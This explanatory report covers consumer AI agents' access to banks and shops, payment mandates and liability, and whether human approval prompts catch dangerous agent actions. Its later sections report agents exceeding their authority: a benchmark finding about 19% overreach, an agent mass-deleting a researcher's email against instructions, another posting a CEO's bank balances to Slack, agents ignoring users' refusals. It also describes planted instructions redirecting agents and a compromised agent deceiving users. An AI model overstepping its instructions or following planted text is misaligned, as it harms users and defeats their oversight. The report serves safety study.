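There is little public evidence that consumer agents have misused bank accounts. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents had reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this. The argument for refusing agents access therefore depends more on what banks can't check than on recorded losses.

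### JPMorgan's refusal

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in. Outside agents may not move money or pay bills from customer accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Ten days later, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that other large US banks were also restricting agents.

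JPMorgan's statement to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, is narrower than the headlines suggest. The bank says it blocks outside agents when it detects them trying to get in by obtaining a customer's banking credentials. That clearly covers an agent that stores the password and signs in from the cloud. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant that works in the customer's own browser after the customer has signed in, since that assistant never obtains the password and is harder to detect.

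Customers can still share data through open-banking providers, companies that pass account information from a bank to other services with the customer's permission. Meta's Muse uses one of them, Plaid, to read balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details. An agent with this access could notice that a customer is about to run short before the rent is due, but the customer would have to transfer money to cover it. Read-only access does more to protect the customer's money than their privacy, because the agent can still see their financial details.

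Even this access depends on terms the bank helped to set. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan fought Plaid over data requests in 2025, after finding that only 13% of them came from customers making transactions. The dispute ended with an agreement for paid access.

JPMorgan is also building its own consumer agent. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset*, which summarises a CNBC report, describes plans to pilot an AI travel agent before the end of the year. Marianne Lake, who runs the bank's consumer business, told Banking Dive that travel is still complicated because someone has to combine flights and hotels, handle changes and deal with disputes. CNBC also reported that the bank expects its next generation of agents to work for hours across several applications with little human involvement. JPMorgan therefore objects to agents it doesn't control, rather than to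 autonomous agents in general.

Other financial companies have set different limits. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, according to Hong. The assistants could analyse portfolios and prepare trades for users to approve, but could not make payments or withdraw money. Robinhood, a US broker, went further by letting third-party agents trade shares and make credit card purchases autonomously, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input*. As Scalable Capital's version shows, the main advantage of involving the institution is that it can offer an agent a connection with no way to withdraw money, which a user who shares a password cannot do.

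### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep agents off its site. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit this. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

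In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court accepted that the assistant had the users' permission but held that it also needed Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is a tool for doing so. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

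They weren't persuaded by Amazon's evidence of danger either. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling is narrow, and the court left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access. That question matters for dots because OpenAI's own computers contact the shop. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) likewise describes the decision as covering agents that run on the shopper's own machine.

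The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and its opinion does not require Amazon to admit an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves users, since Amazon might bring claims against them if they are the ones accessing the site.

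On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In the complaint, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

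Amazon had blocked Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Both statements could be true, since Meta can store a password and keep it hidden from the model, but Amazon can't check.

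### Identifying an agent without a shared login

Browsers send each website a short label, the *user-agent string*, that names the software making the request. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use one that identified its assistant. This would work only with honest developers, because any program can send any label.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to confirm that the request came from that developer's agent and that nobody has altered the signed parts. If the signature also covers the website's address and the time, a thief who copies the request can't use it on another site or a week later. The IETF published a standard for signing web requests in 2024, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

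The signature proves which company's agent is calling, but not that a particular customer sent it or what that customer asked for. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy, meant to cover the customer's permission as well.

Developers also have a reason not to identify their agents. The label Amazon wanted would have let Amazon block the assistant, and a signature would make blocking even easier. Developers are likely to adopt identification widely only where websites offer something in return, such as a reliable connection or fewer fraud checks.

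### Buying a kettle with a signed limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, records the customer's instruction in *mandates*, which are signed statements of what the customer has agreed to. Customers approve the final basket if they are present, or sign the conditions in advance if they won't be.

Suppose the user has had the refund and wants a particular replacement kettle from one named shop, for at most €60 including delivery, by Friday. A purchase could go like this:

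1. The user checks these conditions on a phone and signs them with a key that the agent can't use.
2. The agent contacts the shop, identifies itself with its own signature and asks for a price.
3. The shop signs a basket containing the kettle at €54 and delivery at €4.
4. The payment provider compares the basket with the mandate and issues a token, a substitute for the card number, that works once, at this shop, for €58.
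5. The bank checks the token and the mandate, then approves the payment or asks the user to confirm it.

If delivery costs €7, the total is €61 and the payment fails. It also fails if the agent follows a planted instruction to buy a gift card from another shop.

| Party | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Which company's agent is buying, and whether the basket fits the mandate | Whether the user would have preferred another kettle |
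| Payment provider | The shop, the total, the expiry date and whether the token has been used | What arrives in the parcel |
| Bank | The amount, the payee and whether the user approved the final basket or only the conditions | What the agent read before it chose |
| User | The conditions beforehand and the signed basket afterwards | The payment as it happens, if they aren't present |

The protection depends on how precise the mandate is. If the user had signed a mandate for "a good kettle for up to €60", an agent that bought a poor one for €59 would pass every check. The mandate should also be limited to one purchase, or the agent could buy a second kettle.

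The card networks have similar schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens tied to a registered agent. Visa Intelligent Commerce lets cardholders set spending limits, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests to shops. A bank that already checks card tokens has to change less to support these schemes than to support an entirely new way of paying.

Announcements about these schemes have far outpaced purchases. More than 60 companies backed AP2 at its launch, but that didn't mean their customers could use it. Mastercard planned to enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by the end of 2025, but cardholders can be enabled without making any payments through it. Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases, a tiny number for a network that handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. Use has probably grown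 since, though Poppy was still in development in October 2026. Weak demand may also limit use, since PYMNTS found that only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment details.

### Who pays for an unwanted payment

Dimon has warned that savers who use agents may be liable for the agents' errors, according to The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026). For US bank accounts and debit cards, existing rules partly support that warning. Regulation E protects customers against transfers by someone without authority. But if a customer gives another person access and that person exceeds the permission, the official commentary makes the customer fully liable until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The commentary refers to people such as relatives and colleagues. If the same rule applies to agents,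 a user who shares a login with an agent is liable for transfers that exceed its permission.

US credit cards offer more protection. The law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card networks often waive that. The limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had *apparent authority*, meaning the cardholder made it reasonable for the shop to believe the purchase was authorised. Giving an agent a saved card might create apparent authority. Nearly every US state recognises contracts made by automated software even when nobody reviewed them, so the user can't cancel a purchase merely because a program made it.

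In the European Union, a payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise the bank must refund it, normally by the end of the next business day. Customers can lose up to €50 if someone misuses a stolen card or login, and the whole amount if they were grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent was negligent.

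EU law also requires many online payments to carry a confirmation tied to the exact amount and payee, with exceptions for small and low-risk payments. When a customer confirms a €58 payment to the kettle shop in a banking app, that confirmation therefore does much of what a mandate does.

| What happened | US bank account or debit card | US credit card | EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen login or card | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly | The customer pays at most $50 | Mostly the bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
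| The agent exceeded its instructions | Probably the customer | Unclear, depends on apparent authority | Unclear, depends on the form of consent |
| A planted instruction redirected the agent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is hardest because the attacker never has the login. The user willingly gave it to the agent, and the attacker then caused the payment. If courts treated the agent as a tool, as the judges did in Amazon's case, the payment might count as the user's own. But those judges confined their reasoning to computer-access law, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable to people harmed by its assistant. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't cover an unwanted payment alone.

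A mandate would settle some of these disputes. If the user signed for €60 and the shop took €90, the record shows that the extra €30 was never authorised. If the agent bought the wrong kettle for €58, the same record may help the shop.

### Safety and self-interest

The liability rules weaken one part of the banks' argument, because a bank can't use its own losses as the main reason to refuse agents if customers have to pay for their agents' mistakes. But the bank still has to pay for investigating disputes and can't tell an agent from a thief.

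Banks also stand to lose deposits. The Business Index cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in the UK. An agent that moved idle savings to a better rate would serve its user but deprive the bank of cheap funding. A ban on transfers by outside agents prevents this as well as fraud.

Amazon's motives are mixed too. Constantin writes that Amazon also accuses agents of bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity also warned in its brief that platforms could use criminal law to block competing tools that their users had chosen. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group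 at Columbia University, also urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

Amazon answers by comparing agents to delivery apps, which it says need the agreement of the restaurants they list. The comparison fits a company that resells someone else's goods better than it fits a customer who wants help reading their own order history. Goldman thinks websites need the power to shut out hostile software but tend to claim more of it than they need.

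European payment law offers a compromise. Banks must let licensed companies read accounts and start payments when the customer agrees, and may refuse them only for justified reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. An agent's developer could seek a licence or work through a company that has one. The bank keeps its security checks but can't exclude a company simply for being a competitor.

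JPMorgan has a strong case against agents that sign in with a customer's password, because the bank can't identify them or limit what they do. Those reasons wouldn't justify refusing a signed request from a known agent to pay one bill of a fixed amount. Dimon's phrase "just any outside agent" doesn't rule out such requests. Until the bank accepts them, its customers can let an agent read their accounts through Plaid but must make the payments themselves.

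## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

All four approaches leave some decisions to the user. PAuth prompts the user about a payment that doesn't match the request, the Claude apps return to approval prompts after repeated blocks, and a bank may ask its customer to confirm a transfer. These safeguards work only if the user notices when to refuse.

There are good reasons to expect people to catch dangerous actions. Users know things that a reviewing model hasn't been told, such as whether they also wanted refunds for the three other purchases, or whether they have written to the address on the receipt before. An approval prompt comes before any harm, and the action doesn't happen if the user refuses or doesn't respond. Prompts also don't require the mail provider or the shop to adopt a new standard.

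### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

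Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's counts also show how often the testers and auto mode made the same mistake:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

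If every command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, 943 would have been stopped, up from 937 with auto mode alone. Testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the testers' drop, and Anthropic says that developers can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. But Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

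### How far the result applies

The testers had none of their own property at stake, and people might read more carefully if their photos or savings were at risk. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and professional testers probably understand shell commands better than most people who use an agent for their email.

Anthropic also gave no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode almost certainly didn't get its score by refusing everything, because it blocked very few ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

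A more serious limitation is that the commands were dangerous whatever the tester wanted, so the experiment didn't test the user's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant. For example, a user might notice that the agent was about to cancel the wrong job, a kind of mistake that auto mode often misses.

Anthropic also sells the alternative to manual approval, and it published the result to justify changing its default. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would protect their own mailboxes, but much stronger evidence that people can approve a prompt without taking in its contents.

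### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, a rate Anthropic had put at 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users miss dangerous actions. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which is more revealing. This suggests that they read plans and are willing to say no, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

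Many dangerous actions never reach a prompt, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with all checks off. If users in the other sessions were no better than the hired testers at catching dangerous commands, prompts would stop only about 10% of those commands overall. The true figure could be lower, because some users write rules that allow shell commands without a prompt. The share of active command-line users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

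*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even a careful reader could approve it without realising the danger. The researchers collected only failures, so their figures don't measure how often prompts prevent damage.

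In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner admitted approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another felt that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned them from a beneficiary of the AI into its maintainer.

Some people stop approving each step but still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. That may be a better use of their attention, although an interruption can come too late to stop a message or a payment.

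### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the accounts had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. There was a gap at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

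These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which could by itself create a gap between the two modes. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions from the same amount of work. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that auto mode had blocked, the rate would be 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

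The users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some harmful actions in their sessions may have run without a prompt because the users' own permission rules allowed them, while auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result but adds only modest support, because it can't separate the effect of the approval method from these differences.

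### People supervising mail, travel and shopping

Yan's study is closer to what consumer agents do. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language.

People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the overreaching actions. Most of them approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many real users might welcome. Excluding that call, they approved about a third of the overreaching actions, including 35% of the requests to read private messages and 32% of the requests to buy a $25 lounge pass.

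In a second group, a model handled some actions and sent the others to the participant for approval. It sent all seven overreach actions and only three of the necessary ones. Participants approved 46% of the overreach actions. If the software had instead blocked everything the model sent, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three necessary actions. This was a single set of decisions about 18 scripted actions, but it is a reason to be cautious about designs that leave every doubtful case to the user.

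A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose *allow*, *ask* or *never* for each, and chose *ask* for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked the least overreach, about 40% compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action. None of the necessary actions involved private information, so a rule of *never* for reading it would not have blocked any of them. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose *ask* for this rule, and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages.

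Yan can't say why this group approved more. People who strongly objected to an action may have chosen *never*, which would leave more permissive participants to answer the prompts. But some people also changed their minds. When asked, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor measure of how well people are protected.

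No real money or messages were at stake, and a day of 18 prompts is too short to show much fatigue. The participants also judged actions against a task Yan had given them, and people know their own wishes better than a task someone else assigns.

### Prompts that explain the consequences

An approval prompt may show too little for the user to make a good decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

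The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchasing, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
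| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last version showed the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The software took these facts from its own record of events, not from the agent's account.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from reorganising it is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was about eight percentage points but could plausibly range from a 20-point improvement to a four-point deterioration. A hundred short prompts would take about 27 minutes to read, and a hundred of the best ones about 55 minutes, so an agent could not use them for every action.

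In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their answers, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

An agent can deceive the user before it asks for approval. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people use simulated agents that an attacker had already compromised. One travel agent inflated a competitor's price to steer the user towards another company. An approval prompt could show the correct price of the chosen ticket without revealing the trick. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual when they got just a general warning at the start, compared with 20% with constant reminders and 25% with alerts that interrupted the task. The study measured suspicion, not refusals, but the results suggest that even a well-timed alert will often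 fail when the agent has misrepresented the choice.

### Learning to click through

Researchers studied the same problem in security warnings long before agents existed, including the role of *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar ones. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation.

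*Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (Digital Applied, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of about 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about SSL, the encryption that protects a connection to a website. Some of those decisions were reasonable, because such warnings also appear on harmless sites. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review in which attention began to fall after two or three exposures. This habituation doesn't make all warnings useless, because Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

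An agent can produce many more approval prompts than a browser. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that developers should treat the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

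The rarity of dangerous requests may matter as much as the number of prompts. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the developer Wauters (2026) reports results from a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 games, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. However, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players were looking for them.

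| Test | Decisions per person | Dangerous or unrequested actions | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 50 or more for some | One per session | 14% |
| Yan's group that approved every action | 18 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, short prompt | 12 | Half | 45% |
| Wauters's game | About 10 | About a third | 66% |

People did best when they made few decisions and many of the requests were bad. The tests differed in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause. Still, someone whose agent usually behaves well is more like Anthropic's testers than the game's players.

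### Which requests are worth making

Cutting routine prompts is the most obvious improvement, and both habituation research and the fall from 17% to 5% support it. The direct evidence is weaker. In Yan's study, the group whose model handled some actions received ten prompts instead of 18 but was no better at refusing overreach. Fewer prompts may help only over days or weeks of use, which none of these experiments covered.

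Approving a whole plan replaces many small questions with one that people are more likely to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a programming agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when users supervised them through plans, but these users were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible.

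If the user approves a plan before the agent opens the mailbox, the plan also can't include the shop's address. The plan gives firm protection only if software then enforces it, as CaMeL does.

Checks at chosen points during a task can fill some of these gaps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a model of the time people spend finding and repairing errors to decide when an agent should pause. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The errors were ordinary mistakes, not dangerous actions. In an earlier part of the study, one agent reported clicking 4 July while the screen showed 9 July, which is a good reason for a prompt to show the actual page instead of the agent's description.

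None of these experiments separately tested the rule of asking only about actions that are hard to undo, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. A mistaken refusal causes a short delay, while a mistaken approval can send private information to a stranger, which can't be undone. Software can reliably ask before every use of a tool that sends mail, but it can't as easily recognise every risky action. Even people disagree about which actions are risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

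If a user can rule out an action in advance, such as reading bank statements during a refund, blocking it is safer than choosing *ask*. For the refund itself, the best-supported design is one prompt just before the agent sends the message, showing the text, the recipient, and a note that the address came from an incoming email and is new to the user. None of these experiments measured how many people would spot a forged address with such a prompt. In the test with the 80 volunteers, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the most informative prompt.

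## Do agents stay within their instructions when nobody attacks them?

If people approve many of the unsafe requests they see, it matters how often agents make such requests or act without asking. In an October 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The researchers deliberately put the agents in difficult situations with nothing to stop them, so the figure doesn't predict how often an agent would exceed its authority when managing someone's own mailbox.

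### 286 tasks, each with a temptation

The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, drawing on news reports, online forums, legal documents and earlier research. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, shopping, finance and healthcare.

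Each task consists of the user's instruction, a list of outcomes that count as finishing, and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any of the listed unauthorised actions, even if it causes no harm. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it then reports the correct fix.

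*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), another benchmark, divides authority more finely, into the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the extent of the task and how long the permission lasts.

Zhang and colleagues used only an instruction to forbid certain actions, which remained technically possible, and made sure the agent could finish every task without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused anything on the forbidden list, but otherwise stayed silent.

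Most of the situations that could lead an agent to exceed its instructions were ordinary. The request might be vague, or an expired instruction might still be in the agent's memory. Sometimes an urgent-looking item appeared next to the one the user had mentioned, or the permitted route took more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

The other 118 tasks contained planted malicious text, but leaving them out probably wouldn't lower the overall figure. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs with an ordinary temptation and 17.6% with a malicious one. If the rate for all the malicious tasks were 17.6%, the rate for the tasks without malicious text would be about 20%.

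A separate model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its decisions. One disagreement shows that the limits of an instruction can be unclear. The user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues and ticket tier. The person counted this as exceeding the AI agent's authority, but the model didn't.

### What changed the rate

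The study covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model ran in three harnesses, at low and high settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Model | Exceeded authority, all runs | Low reasoning | High reasoning | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% |
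| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol a little and made Claude Sonnet 5 slightly worse. GPT-5.6 Sol also exceeded its authority more often in Anthropic's harness (18.9% of runs) than in OpenAI's (13.5%), so testing a model in one product gives only limited evidence of how it will behave in another.

Agents took the forbidden action in 17.9% of runs where it would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

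The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination of model, reasoning level and harness. In 24.3% of these sets of three runs, the agent exceeded its authority at least once. If these tasks had the usual rate of about 19% and each run were independent, the figure would be about 47%. Agents therefore seem to fail repeatedly on the same tasks rather than at random. A task that has gone well several times is probably safer than average, as long as nothing about it changes.

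The study did not test any remedy. Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority less often (14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%), but this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. The simulated user refused every forbidden action, whereas the people in Yan's study often approved them.

The agent contacted the user in 313 of the runs where it exceeded its authority, but in 214 of those it did so only after the first forbidden action. That is a reason to have the harness, rather than the model, decide when to prompt the user.

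### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher and director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked the agent on 23 February 2026 to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

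Her real inbox was much bigger. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses often replace older text in a long session with a summary. This apparently removed the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting mail, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her Mac mini.

When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and had violated it. This doesn't rule out the memory explanation, because her question reminded the agent of the instruction. A model can also produce a plausible confession without any record of why it acted.

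Yue had effectively asked for an approval prompt, but only in the model's instructions, which no software enforced. A harness that paused for approval before every deletion would have worked even after the model lost the instruction. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been simpler still, since an agent doesn't need to delete anything to make suggestions. Yue could have granted permission to delete later, once she had chosen which messages to remove.

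Automatic review might have caught the deletions. A reviewer such as Claude Code's classifier could have lost the same instruction, but it might still have blocked a mass deletion under its general rules against destroying data. A sandbox on the Mac mini wouldn't have protected messages on the mail provider's servers.

### Shane Mac's bank balances

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* that the agent posted a "monthly financial audit" under Mac's name in the executives' Slack channel at Mac's company. The audit included his balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending on a home gym in a barn.

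*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. On a shared computer, one agent may be able to open files or use logins that another has saved, even if the two do unrelated jobs.

Read-only access to the bank doesn't prevent this kind of leak. It stops an agent from moving money, but doesn't control what happens to the information after the agent has read it:

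1. The agent requests the balance, and the bank allows the request because it changes nothing.
2. The balance is now text in the agent's working memory, or in a file on its computer.
3. The agent puts that text in a Slack message, and Slack accepts it because the user has allowed the agent to post.

Each service enforces its own permission correctly, but the bank never receives the Slack message, and Slack has no record that the numbers came from a bank. The information can reach the wrong people without anyone stealing a password or planting an instruction.

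Users therefore have to consider an agent's connections together. If the agent that reads the bank account can't post to Slack, and no other agent can open its files, this leak can't happen. Meta's Rule of Two would allow one agent to both read the account and post to Slack if it read nothing untrustworthy.

An approval prompt would probably have helped if it had shown Mac the channel and the full text, but one that asked only whether to post the monthly audit might not have. A reviewing model could have flagged the bank balances as inappropriate for that channel, but it might also have treated the company's Slack as a safe destination. If the shared computer was the cause, giving each agent its own sandbox would have helped, but putting them all in one sandbox would have left the files shared.

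CaMeL's data labels could also have blocked the post, if they listed Mac as the only permitted reader of the balance.

Researchers have also criticised Grok's agents for ignoring refusals. An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), reports that agents tried to reach mail and calendars even after users had said no. A refusal is reliable only if software also removes the connection, so that the agent's next attempt fails.

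### Incidents at Meta and Anthropic

In another case at Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted a reply there without approval, although the reply was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed its incorrect advice, which briefly exposed sensitive data, according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, which quotes The Verge.

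The agent ran in what Meta described as a secure development environment, but this didn't prevent the post, presumably because the agent had permission to use the forum. Read-only access would have prevented it. So would a prompt asking the engineer to approve the post, if the engineer had refused.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents involving its own agents. The company says many dangerous actions happen because an agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user wanted, or because it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as its own.

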